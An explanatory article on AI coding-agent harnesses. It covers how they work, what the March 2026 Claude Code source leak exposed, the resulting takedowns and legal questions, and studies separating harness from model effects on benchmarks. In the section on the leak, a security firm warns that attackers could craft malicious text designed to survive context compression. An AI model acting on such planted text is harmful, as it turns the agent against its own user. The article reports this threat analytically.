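# Does releasing AI agent harness code help competitors catch up?

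## What is an agent harness, and what would a competitor gain access to?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It reads files, runs commands, takes in the results and continues until the task is done. A model can't do this alone, because it only takes in and puts out text and keeps no memory between calls (Grootendorst, 2026, *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses*). The harness is separate software that gives the model its instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The best-known harnesses are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, which are all tools for programmers.

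OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source code closed, although a packaging error exposed it in March 2026. A competitor that obtains such code may get much of what makes the agent good, or only the software around a model it still lacks. That depends on how much of the work the harness does and how much the model does, which a single task is enough to show.

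### One task through the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), from OpenAI, follows a user's request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Before the model receives the request, the harness puts it at the end of a much longer prompt. The prompt also contains standing instructions for the particular model, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, the folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, and the current working directory. Codex sends the prompt to a server, which converts it into tokens (the numbered units of text that a model processes) and runs the model.

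The model's first reply is a request to run a shell command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back. Now that the prompt includes the file, the model can request an edit that adds the diagram, and the harness makes that edit too. One user request may take hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model replies with a message that contains no tool request, here one telling the user that the diagram is in place.

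Harnesses differ in what else can end the loop. Mini-SWE-agent, a research harness of about 100 lines from Princeton and Stanford, stops when it reaches a limit on cost or number of steps. The open-source harness OpenHands checks for five signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeating an action and getting the same result. Hermes, from the developer Nous Research, has a check that can keep the loop running when the model tries to finish too early.

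Each round of the loop resends the full conversation, so if each round adds *k* tokens, *n* rounds send *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*), or about *kn*²/2, tokens in total. Codex starts each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, which lets the server reuse its earlier computation. The computation needed to run the model then grows roughly in proportion to the conversation's length. Bolin describes an early bug in which Codex listed some tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to prevent the reuse. Much of harness engineering consists of small details like keeping the tools in a consistent order.

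### The parts of a harness

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six runtime components, while Barbaste and colleagues count seven subsystems. The two differ mostly in where they place the boundaries between components. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most convenient source for seeing how the parts work, as it adds small versions of five common components to mini-SWE-agent.

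Tools are the actions the model can take. Mini-SWE-agent offers only one, a command line, so the model has to do everything by typing commands. Hu and colleagues added four more, which read a bounded part of a file, write a file, change a passage within a file, and find files by name pattern. The March 2026 source of Claude Code defines 43 tools. A specialised tool can return a short, clean result where a raw command might return thousands of lines, so the choice of tools also affects what information reaches the model.

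Context compression keeps text within a model's context window, the limit on how much it can take in at once. The version by Hu and colleagues first saves oversized outputs to disk, leaving only a file path and a short preview in the prompt. It then trims old messages and, if the text is still too long, has a language model write a summary. The commercial products do something similar at fixed thresholds. According to *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark of long programming projects, Claude Code compresses at about 80 percent of a 200,000-token window and Codex at about 90 percent of a 272,000-token one. Anthropic found that compression alone could not sustain long tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its engineers turned to full resets, which start a fresh context from a handoff document.

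The harness gives the model a to-do list for planning. In the version by Hu and colleagues, the list holds at most ten items, with no more than one in progress. Their harness puts the current list back into the prompt and adds a reminder when the model has not updated it for several rounds. A subagent is a second run of a model on part of the task, such as testing. It starts with an empty history and a restricted set of tools, and it returns a report to the main agent, so the intermediate steps stay out of the main agent's context. Skills are written procedures, such as how to diagnose a failed build. The prompt includes only a short catalogue of them, and the model loads the full text of a skill when it needs it.

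Permissions determine which actions run immediately, which need the user's approval and which the harness refuses. Codex combines written rules, a model that reviews requests for approval, and a sandbox, which uses the operating system to limit what a command can access. *Inside Claude Code* describes a separate permission gate for each of Claude Code's more than 40 tools. These controls protect the user's computer but do little to make the model a better programmer.

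Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex had grown to about 1.1 million lines by July 2026, roughly ten thousand times the size of mini-SWE-agent's core. Most of the code in the large products is for safety, user experience and extensibility. About three-fifths of OpenCode, a popular open-source harness, consists of its terminal, web and desktop interfaces and the libraries other programs use to connect to it. The number of lines in a release is therefore a poor guide to its value to a competitor.

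Many papers call a harness a "scaffold", including Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares thirteen open-source coding agents. Some engineers use "scaffold" only for the bare structural code and "harness" for the finished product, but usage varies enough that Hugging Face published *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) to clarify it. An evaluation harness is different because it wraps an agent rather than a model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term for the infrastructure that runs a test from end to end, which includes handing out the tasks, recording the steps and grading the results.

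### What the code contains and what it leaves out

A harness's source code contains the control loop, prompts, tool descriptions, compression rules and permission system. A competent engineer can read it and learn which problems the developer ran into and how the developer solved them.

Harness code does not include the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model itself. The harness only sends text to wherever the weights run. When Claude Code's source became public, Mint Security's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* noted that the exposed files included no weights, customer data or credentials. Harness code also lacks the training data and the training environments, which are the practice tasks and automatic graders a developer uses to improve its model. A competitor with the code would still need computing power to train a model. Guo and colleagues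 cite 30.84 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for training the largest Llama 3.1 model.

Server-side systems are easier to overlook, because a reader of the code may mistake them for part of the harness. For example, the code for Codex is public, but when Codex runs with an OpenAI model, it calls an OpenAI server to compress the context. The server returns an encrypted block that, in Bolin's account, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The public code includes the call to the server but not the code that does the compression. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex falls back on a plain request for a summary when it runs with another company's model. An OpenAI model's reasoning from earlier steps also passes through Codex in encrypted form, and only OpenAI's servers can decrypt it.

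Sometimes a competitor would also need abilities that are in the model's weights. *SWE-Milestone* describes the models that its researchers ran in Codex as trained to work across several context windows in succession. A competitor who copied the harness could trigger the handover from one window to the next, but would still need a model that can continue the work smoothly afterwards.

### Four degrees of exposure

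"Releasing the harness" can mean several things, since a developer can expose its code to different degrees.

The harness of a hosted agent runs on the developer's own servers, so outsiders can only send it tasks and look at what comes back. A competitor can study its behaviour and guess at its design. Rombaut had to leave out Cursor's AI backend and GitHub Copilot Workspace because their code was not open to inspection.

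A compiled program runs on the user's machine, but its code is in a form that is hard for people to read. Anthropic distributes Claude Code this way, and Google does the same with Antigravity CLI, the closed successor to its open Gemini CLI. Outsiders can still run the program, time it and see which files and commands it uses. In many cases, they can also read a good deal of its traffic with the model.

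Competitors who can read a harness's source code don't have to guess how it works. Having the code doesn't by itself give them the right to copy it. After an accidental leak, competitors can learn from the design, but a company that copies the code into its own product takes a legal risk.

A competitor that has the source code and a licence to reuse it doesn't have to design the harness or rewrite the code. Google published Gemini CLI under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and the Chinese company Alibaba built its own harness, Qwen Code, from a copy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has released its DeepSeek Harness under the MIT licence, which is similarly permissive, TechNode reported.

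### Running a closed harness with another company's model

A competitor that only wants to use the harness may not need its source code. Claude Code sends its requests to an internet address that users can change in the settings. DeepSeek's *Integrate with Claude Code* tells users to replace Anthropic's address with DeepSeek's and then start Claude Code as usual. DeepSeek's server then uses its V4 Pro model for requests meant for Anthropic's large Opus models, and a cheaper DeepSeek model for requests meant for the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. LiteLLM's *Use Claude Code with Non-Anthropic Models* explains how to connect to OpenAI and Google models through an intermediary program that translates the formats. Anthropic says it does not support routing Claude Code to other companies' models, but it leaves the address configurable because many firms send their traffic through a gateway to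 control costs and keep logs. Codex also has a configurable address.

A harness shipped as a compiled program still reveals some of its contents. The model has to receive the instructions and tool descriptions, so whoever operates the server receives them too. Anthropic documents the requests that Claude Code makes for gateway operators, along with the features that stop working if a gateway fails to forward parts of them. The logic on the user's machine stays hidden, including when to compress the conversation, how to check a command before running it, and what to do after an error.

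Some of a harness's functions depend on the model provider's server, so a competitor does not get them with the program. DeepSeek's *Using the Anthropic API* lists which of Anthropic's server features DeepSeek reproduces. DeepSeek fully supports ordinary tool calls and provides web search through its own service, but it has no equivalent for results from Anthropic's server-side code execution and ignores the markers a harness uses to tell the server what to cache. A harness may therefore run well with a competitor's model but lack some of the features it has with its original one. To change the harness itself, whether to suit its own model or to build it into a product, the competitor would need the source code or would have to write its own version.

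### Measuring the gap

The capability gap is the difference between two developers' best systems. Benchmarks usually measure capability by the resolve rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives agents real problem reports from public Python projects and counts a solution only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking others. If the leader's agent resolves 80 percent of tasks and the competitor's resolves 70 percent, the gap is 10 percentage points.

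The same gap can also be measured in months, as the time since the leader first reached the competitor's current score. Converting points to months requires a rate of progress. Anthropic reports in its article on evaluations that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40 to over 80 percent in one year, an average of more than three points a month. At that rate, a ten-point gain takes about three months. But scores bunch together as they near a benchmark's ceiling, so the same delay produces a smaller gap in points. Suppose the leader scores 40, 60, 72 and 78 percent in successive quarters and the competitor follows exactly three months behind. The gap falls from 20 points to 12 and then to 6 while the delay stays the same, so a claim that rivals are "catching up" needs to specify whether it means points or months.

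Every such score measures a model and a harness together. To isolate the value of the leader's harness, one would run the competitor's model in both harnesses and compare the scores. If that model resolves 70 percent of the tasks in its own harness and 73 percent in the leader's, the leader's code closes 3 points of the 10-point gap in the example above. The other 7 come from the leader's model, or from a fit between that model and its harness that a competitor cannot reproduce by copying the prompts or tools.

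### Two positions

One camp holds that the harness is a large part of a lab's advantage and that releasing it helps rivals. TechTalks states the idea in the title of *Why harness engineering is becoming the new AI moat* (2026), where a moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. After the leak, eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* said that companies in AI coding now compete over the best harness, not only the smartest model. Raschka writes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the surrounding system matters as much as the model in many applications, and Grootendorst thinks it may matter even more. Hu and colleagues cite public results on SWE-bench Verified, where the best and worst harnesses with the same model differ by 19.4 points, nearly as much as the 22.8 points between Claude models in the same harness. If these differences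 carry over to the leading products, a lab that publishes its harness gives rivals an improvement that they would otherwise have to seek through training.

The other camp thinks the advantage lies in the model's weights and training. When DeepSeek introduced its own harness, with source code, it called the model "the soul of an agent". Barbaste and colleagues observe that mini-SWE-agent, at 100 lines, has reported scores in the same range as systems a thousand times its size, although the developers measured these scores themselves and used different models. Guo and colleagues describe how developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which earlier harnesses had to handle. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, expects more capabilities to move into the model while permissions and sandboxing remain outside it. On this view, a competitor that copies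 a harness gets the part of the agent it could have built anyway, and some of that code will be obsolete when the next model arrives.

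## What did the 2026 Claude Code leak expose, and what did others do with it?

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally made the source code of Claude Code, a leading harness it had kept closed, available to every competitor. The company had published a routine update, version 2.1.88, to npm, the public registry from which developers download software packages. Such packages normally contain only the finished program, but this one also included a source map, a debugging file that links the program back to the code engineers wrote. The file pointed to a zip archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*.

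The archive held about 512,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, announced the find on X at about 4:23 a.m. Eastern time. A post linking to the code drew more than 30 million views, according to *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* (Ghaffary and Anderson).

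Anthropic confirmed that the release had included "some internal source code" and called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". No model weights, sensitive customer data or credentials leaked, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026).

Competitors already knew something about Claude Code before the 2026 leak. An early version had leaked in much the same way in February 2025, and outside developers had reverse-engineered the program since. Anthropic also kept a public repository for Claude Code, which, according to *Claude Code Exposed* (2026), offered configuration templates, eleven example plugins and examples of hooks (user-defined commands that the harness runs at set moments, such as just before a tool call). Outsiders could use the repository to learn how to extend Claude Code, and the 2026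 leak then showed them how it worked internally.

### What a competitor could learn from the code

Much of the code manages what the model sees. According to *Claude Code Source Analysis*, a guide for people learning from the leak, the harness collects the current branch, recent changes, and a file of project instructions called CLAUDE.md before the model receives the first request. The harness doesn't reread files that haven't changed. It also cuts long tool outputs and keeps short previews of material it has saved to disk.

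Claude Code's harness puts a marker in the prompt between the part that stays the same, such as the tool descriptions, and the part that changes each round. This saves computation in the same way as Codex's repeated prompts. A forked subagent starts with an identical copy of the main agent's context, so it can also reuse the computation already stored for that context. Several can therefore work in parallel with little extra computation.

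When a conversation grows too long, Claude Code compresses it by having a forked subagent write a summary, according to *what we can all learn from the claude code source* (2026). The subagent first works through the material in a scratchpad, which the harness deletes before adding the summary to the conversation. The harness then restores the files the agent opened most recently.

The harness gives the model dedicated code-search tools in place of raw shell commands. One searches text, and another finds files by name pattern. A third connects to a language server, a program that lets a code editor jump to a function's definition or list everything that calls it.

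Claude Code also keeps notes on each session in a document with headings for the current status, the files involved, errors and their fixes, and lessons learned. A background process that Anthropic's engineers called a "dream" agent tidies the stored memory files after 24 hours and five sessions. If a memory file is more than a day old, the harness warns the model that it may be out of date.

Most of these mechanisms have a counterpart in harnesses whose code was already open. The record of what had gone wrong is rarer. *what we can all learn from the claude code source* calls the code "accumulated postmortem residue". The harness stops retrying a failed compression after a set number of attempts because Anthropic's data showed sessions spending 250,000 tokens on retries that could not succeed. Engineers rewrote a cache after it leaked 300 megabytes of memory, and a comment in the password-storage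 code refers to a particular incident with CrowdStrike's security software. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* (2026) finds evidence of another hidden expense, the work of fitting each new model into a mature harness. (It also describes code meant to stop competitors from training on Claude's outputs.)

A competitor would normally learn such things by running a product for many users and dealing with its failures. But a fix only helps a competitor that has the same problem. Any harness that compresses context could use the limit on retries, while the cache repair is of little use to Codex, which is written in another programming language and has its own caches.

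The code also revealed products that Anthropic had not released. The Innovation Attorney counts 44 feature flags, switches that hide finished or nearly finished functions from users. According to Axios, the hidden functions included a persistent assistant that keeps working while the user is idle, and a way to review past sessions and apply their lessons to later ones. The code also contained more evidence of an upcoming model, internally named Capybara, which Anthropic had accidentally revealed a few days earlier. Competitors could not have found most of this by studying the released product. The information loses value quickly, though, because competitors can see each feature once Anthropic releases it.

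### Raschka's argument about the harness

Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on building language models, concluded from the leaked code that Claude Code outperforms Claude's chat website mainly because of its harness, according to daily.dev's summary of his post, titled *Claude Code's Real Secret Sauce Isn't the Model*. He credits the project context, caching, dedicated tools, control of context length, session notes and subagents. He suggests that models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (the maker of Kimi) might do equally well in the same software.

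Raschka reasons in *Components of A Coding Agent* that the leading models had very similar basic capabilities by spring 2026, so the harness could often decide which product worked better. He suspects that GLM-5, an open-weight model from China, would perform about as well in a similar harness as GPT-5.4 in Codex or Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. He calls this speculation. He adds that a model usually benefits from extra training for its particular harness, and notes that OpenAI for a time maintained a separate Codex variant of GPT-5.3.

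The comparison with the chat website isn't enough to support the conclusion about competitors. A chat website can't run a project's tests or search its files, so almost any harness should beat it at programming. Competitors such as OpenAI already had harnesses that could do both. For them, the relevant comparison is between Claude Code's harness and their own, and that difference could be small even if having a harness at all makes an enormous difference.

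Raschka's teaching example also supports this view. He built a small coding agent in plain Python with simple versions of six components, including caching, memory and subagents. If these components explain most of Claude Code's strength, competitors didn't need leaked code to get them. The leak matters more if the strength comes from details such as the limit on retries or the exact wording of the tool descriptions, but Raschka doesn't separate the effect of such details from that of the components.

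His caveat about training matters because, if GLM-5 needs extra training to get the most out of Claude Code's tools, part of the advantage comes from how well Claude and its harness work together, and copying the files would not transfer that part. Others can test this without the leaked source by running other companies' models in the ordinary Claude Code program.

### A blueprint or an embarrassment?

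Press reports mostly described the leak as helpful to competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* said competitors now had a blueprint for Claude Code's capabilities, which weakened Anthropic's edge. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* called the insight into its design a gold mine for competitors. Neither article gives an example of a competitor whose product had improved.

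Others thought the leak was mainly an embarrassment. Axios concluded that it "won't sink Anthropic", though it would give competitors a free engineering education. The developer Soon Seah Toh wrote in *The Secret Sauce Leaked. Turns Out There Was No Secret* that readers had expected something exotic and had not found it. In support of this view, the weights stayed private, much of the design was already known, and several companies had published their own harnesses. The leak was embarrassing because Anthropic had a reputation for putting safety first, and this was its second accidental disclosure within days.

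These opinions conflict less than they seem to. Studying the leaked code can save a competitor months of engineering without moving its product ahead of Anthropic's. The saving is probably largest for a newcomer without a working harness and smallest for OpenAI or Google. eWeek observed that developers soon turned a public copy of the code into a browsable guide with notes on each subsystem, so the lessons reached the whole market. They may help competitors catch up with Anthropic, but they give no competitor an advantage over another.

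The leak probably also made Anthropic's customers more vulnerable to attack, which would not help competitors improve their agents. The security firm Straiker, which Ghaffary and Anderson quote, warned that attackers could study how Claude Code compresses its context and write malicious text designed to survive compression.

### Copies, takedowns and claw-code

Within hours, developers had copied the code to many accounts on GitHub, the main website for sharing source code. Anthropic responded with a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law under which a website removes material when a copyright owner complains. News outlets soon reported that about 8,000 copies had been removed, but *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) counts about that many separate notices.

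Ars Technica instead describes a single notice that named one repository and nearly 100 of its forks. A fork is a personal copy of a repository, which GitHub keeps linked to the original in a network. Anthropic alleged that all or most of the forks infringed its copyright as much as the original did, so GitHub disabled the whole network of about 8,100 repositories. GitHub had handled an Anthropic complaint the same way a year earlier. According to its published record from March 2025, GitHub applied that notice to all 438 repositories in the network because the network had more than 100.

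In 2026 the fork network also included forks of Anthropic's official public repository, which held plugins and examples. The notice therefore took down thousands of repositories that did not contain the leaked code. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest. The figure of 8,000 reflects the reach of the takedown and is a poor measure of how many people had copied the source. Copies also remained on platforms the takedown did not reach. The Innovation Attorney mentions Gitlawb, a decentralised platform that said publicly it would not remove the material.

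By then, Sigrid Jin, a developer from Korea, had used OpenAI's Codex to rebuild the core of the harness in Python overnight and had published it as claw-code. More than 100,000 GitHub users bookmarked the repository, which Jenkins describes as the fastest-growing in the site's history. Jin said free credit from Elon Musk's xAI to use its Grok model had helped greatly with the rewrite.

The project soon moved to Rust, a language that produces faster programs, and its developers tracked how much of the original they had reproduced. *PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026), dated 1 April, compares the new code with a copy of Anthropic's source. It describes the port's core as solid but the port as still materially behind in six areas. For example, the port had far fewer tools, and it could load a user's hook settings but mostly could not run the hooks. On 3 April, the project had 48,599 lines of Rust by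 three authors, according to *Parity Status* (2026).

The clearest result of the leak is that a few people, with AI coding tools and the original source to consult, could produce a working outline of a commercial harness in days. We don't know whether they needed the leak to work that fast, because nobody had a similar team build a harness in the same time without the source. Producing 48,599 lines in three days also doesn't show that the code was good.

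### What the law lets a competitor do

Copyright protects how a program is written, but not the ideas behind it or what it does. A competitor can read that Claude Code uses a forked subagent to compress its context, and then write its own software that works that way. Copying Anthropic's files into a product could infringe copyright. The safest way to rewrite the program is in a clean room, where the programmers have never seen the original code and work only from what the program does.

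Claw-code's developers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's proprietary source in it. But the team had access to Anthropic's code and compared its own work with it, so the project was not a clean room in the usual sense. Jenkins thinks a court might well see claw-code as a derivative work, one based so closely on an earlier work that it needs the owner's permission. She calls the question legally untested.

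Anthropic might have trouble proving that it owns the copyright in all of the code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling. Jenkins cites reports that Claude Code wrote about 90 percent of its own code. But Venable's *When Proprietary Code Escapes* points out that people who select, arrange or edit AI output can earn protection for their contribution, so the AI-written code is not automatically free to copy. In a lawsuit, Anthropic might have to show which parts its engineers shaped, and no court has examined a large AI-written program in that way.

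A competitor that had copied some code could also argue fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Courts accepted such arguments when the game companies Sega and Sony sued over code copied to make compatible products. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court let Google copy the parts of Oracle's Java interface that programmers needed to apply their existing skills. Jenkins doubts that these cases apply to a program that does the same job as the original, particularly if it could take subscribers from Anthropic.

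Trade-secret law protects ideas as well as code, so it would be more useful to Anthropic if it still applied. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. According to The Innovation Attorney, Anthropic's position on the second condition is badly weakened because it put the code on a public registry and had made a similar mistake the year before. People who downloaded the package in the normal way did nothing improper to get it. Anthropic's best remaining claim would be against a company that knew the code had leaked by accident and used it to build a competing product. But according to Venable, wide disclosure can end a secret's protection altogether, which would weaken even that claim.

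Patents are the other way to protect a method. According to The Innovation Attorney, a public disclosure can start a one-year deadline for a patent application. For anything first disclosed in the leak, that deadline would be the end of March 2027. Unless Anthropic holds or obtains such patents, a competitor has considerable freedom to build the same mechanisms in its own code. The legal risk rises if the competitor copies files or has an AI model translate them into another programming language. No court has yet decided how closely such a translation can resemble the original, or whether anything in the leaked code is still a secret.

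### Has anyone measured an effect?

No benchmark scores for claw-code appear to have been published. The tests in *Parity Status* run 10 scripted scenarios with a mock service in place of a real model. They can show whether the program sends the right requests and handles the replies, but not whether an agent repairs more bugs in claw-code than in another harness. The benchmark *Claw-SWE-Bench* has a similar name but tests harnesses in the style of OpenClaw, an unrelated project.

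Claw-code's popularity shows that the leak attracted enormous interest, but it doesn't show that the program is useful. By June 2026, the project had more than 193,000 stars and 109,000 forks, according to *Treat the README warning as the product boundary* (2026). A star is a bookmark that takes one click. People fork projects to keep a backup or out of curiosity, and may never run the code. UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the project's own introduction, describes the project as "not the serious production project" and compares it to a museum exhibit. It refers people with actual work to do to two other harnesses.

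Competitors adopted features from Claude Code in the months after the leak. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that Codex had copied Claude Code's hook names word for word. Codex had also added a tool for importing a user's Claude Code sessions and settings, and OpenHands could now read Claude Code's plugin format. Developers could have written all of this without the leaked code, because the hook examples and plugins were public before the leak, and a user's sessions and settings are files on that user's own computer. These features also mainly make it easier for customers to switch, and probably do little for the resolve rate.

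Nobody seems to have measured a change in market position either. Anthropic was still private in March 2026, so it had no daily share price that could fall on the news. Its last valuation, $380 billion, came from a funding round that February. User or revenue figures alone would not show the leak's effect, since they also depend on prices, new models and competitors' marketing.

The same difficulty affects any later gain by a competitor. Everyone could get the code on the same day, so there is no comparable group of companies that lacked access to it. Developers were releasing new models and revising their harnesses throughout 2026, and would have made some progress without the leak. Some may have already studied the version that leaked in 2025. A company that did use the code in 2026 has a legal reason not to say so. If a competitor's benchmark score rose by five points between March and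 July, it would be hard to tell how much of the rise, if any, came from the leak.

The study by Barbaste and colleagues can't resolve this, because it describes how the harnesses are built but doesn't test them on tasks, and its first edition came out after the leak. Codex would allow a better test, since its older versions remain public. A researcher could run one model on the same tasks in the March 2026 and July 2026 versions to measure how much the harness had improved. To connect the improvement with the leak, the researcher would then need to find something in the newer code that outsiders could not have learned from Claude Code before 31 March, such as its method of stripping the scratchpad from a summary. Even a match could be coincidence, since engineers working on the same problem often arrive at the same solution.

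## How much of an agent's performance comes from the harness?

Researchers can't directly measure how much the 2026 Claude Code leak helped competitors, but they can run the same model in several harnesses and compare the scores. If the scores hardly differ, competitors have little to gain from a leaked or published harness. Published estimates vary widely. The harness accounts for 38 percent of the differences between agents in one analysis and 8 percent in another, and some models score more than 30 points lower in one harness than in another. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different kinds of harnesses and calculated their percentages from different totals.

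### Splitting a score into parts

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, set out the calculation most clearly. They treat every score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + pairing effect + noise

In symbols, a run's score is *y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *ε*, where *μ* is the overall average. The model effect, *α*, is a model's average across all the harnesses minus the overall average. The harness effect, *β*, is a harness's average across all the models minus the overall average. The pairing effect, *γ*, is the part of a pair's average that *μ*, *α* and *β* don't explain. It can arise, for example, when a harness has tools that suit one model. Noise, *ε*, is the difference between a single run's score and the average for that pair, and it arises because a model rarely takes exactly the same steps twice.

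An invented example has two models and two harnesses. Each pair runs the benchmark twice, and the table gives the resolve rates in percent.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 and 75 (average 80) | 65 and 55 (average 60) | 70 |
| Model B | 55 and 45 (average 50) | 55 and 45 (average 50) | 50 |
| Harness's average | 65 | 55 | 60 |

The overall average is 60. Model A averages 70, so its effect is +10, and Model B's is −10. The harness effects are +5 for X and −5 for Y. From the model and harness effects alone, Model A in harness X would score 60 + 10 + 5 = 75. The pair averages 80, so its pairing effect is +5. The other three pairs each have a pairing effect of +5 or −5. The noise is the 5-point difference between each run and its pair's average.

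Each source's share of the variance is the sum of its squared effects over all eight runs, divided by the total for all sources. The model contributes 8 × 10² = 800, and the harness, the pairing and the noise contribute 8 × 5² = 200 each. The total is 1,400, so the model accounts for 57 percent of the variance and the other three for 14 percent each. The contributions add up to the total variation only if every model runs in every harness equally often.

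Squaring the effects exaggerates the difference between them. The two harnesses' averages are 10 points apart and the two models' averages are 20 points apart, yet the harness's share is only a quarter of the model's. The share is also an average over all the pairs, so it can hide differences between models. If the developer of Model B got hold of harness X and switched to it from Y, it would gain nothing, because Model B scores 50 with both. The 10-point difference between the harnesses' averages comes entirely from Model A. A competitor's gain therefore depends on how well the new harness suits its own model.

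### Two public leaderboards

Public leaderboards hold more runs than most researchers could afford to make. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified that developers had submitted between October 2023 and September 2026. Each run covers 500 tasks, which makes 83,000 results. Bulut, who works on educational measurement at the University of Alberta, treats the leaderboard as an exam in which the agents are the candidates and the tasks are the questions. The analysis estimates the ability of each agent and the difficulty of each task at the same time:

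log-odds of success = model + harness + pairing − difficulty of the task

Log-odds express a probability on a scale where zero is an even chance and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Most pairs appear only once, so the pairing term also includes noise between runs and any differences the labels don't record, such as a newer version of the harness. The table gives the shares in percent, with 95 percent intervals where Bulut reports them.

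| Runs | Model | Harness | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53 | 38 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 109 runs with one named model | 68 | 24 | 7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81 (54–93) | 14 (2–39) | 5 (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88 (82–93) | 8 (4–14) | 4 (2–6) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, 98 crossed runs | 91 | 5 | 4 |

The 38 percent in the first row is misleading. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one harness, and 39 of the 65 harnesses appear with only one model. If a start-up enters its own model in its own harness, and neither appears anywhere else, the data can't show whether a high score comes from the model or the harness. The software still divides the credit between them, mostly according to its built-in assumptions about how the two effects vary. The harness share already falls to 24 percent in the second row, which leaves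 out runs with no named model or with several models.

For a fairer comparison, Bulut removed every run whose model appears in only one harness or whose harness appears with only one model, and repeated this until there were no such runs left. The 35 remaining runs cover ten models and ten harnesses. Their harness share is 14 percent, but with so few runs the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The SWE-bench data are therefore still consistent with the original 38 percent, but are no longer good evidence for it.

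Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is the better source. More than half of its models were tested in more than one harness, and most runs included five attempts at each task. Its intervals are much narrower, with an upper bound of 14 percent for the harness share.

Knowing an agent's harness as well as its model improves predictions of its score only a little, if at all. Bulut also tested this by predicting the scores of runs without seeing their results. For Terminal-Bench runs whose model and harness both appear in other runs, predictions based only on the model's other runs miss by 4.9 points on average, while predictions that also use the harness miss by 4.1 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the errors are 7.2 points without the harness and 7.4 points with it.

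A share of 8 percent can still make a practical difference. If an average agent has a 50 percent chance of solving a Terminal-Bench task, then by Bulut's estimates a harness one standard deviation above the average, which is better than about five in six harnesses, raises that chance to just over 61 percent. A model one standard deviation above the average raises it to 82 percent.

The pairing effects are mostly small, but there are exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its best result among the crossed runs, 53 percent, with an agent from the software company EPAM. With GPT-4o, the same agent resolved only 26 percent, while two other harnesses resolved 38 to 39 percent.

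### Three models in three harnesses

Leaderboard results make it hard to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, because each team chooses both, and a team with the newest model may also have the most time to tune its harness. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* by running every combination of three open-weight models and three harnesses themselves. One harness, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. The benchmark has 642 tasks and is a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the percentage of tasks resolved.

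| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Changing the harness moved GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's scores by less than two points, though it changed Kimi K3's token use considerably. Inkling scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode. These scores are close to the ceiling, so a harder subset of 51 tasks is a useful check. GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of them in every harness, and Kimi K3 solved between 41 and 45. Inkling solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi.

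Dan and colleagues report that the model explains 2.7 percent of the variance and the harness 0.3 percent. These figures differ greatly from Bulut's because they are shares of a different total. Dan and colleagues measure the variance across 5,778 individual pass-or-fail results. Task difficulty explains 32 percent of it. Another 65 percent follows no consistent pattern, as when a model solves a task in one harness and fails it in another although neither harness is better overall. Bulut separates out task difficulty and the luck of single attempts before comparing the agents.

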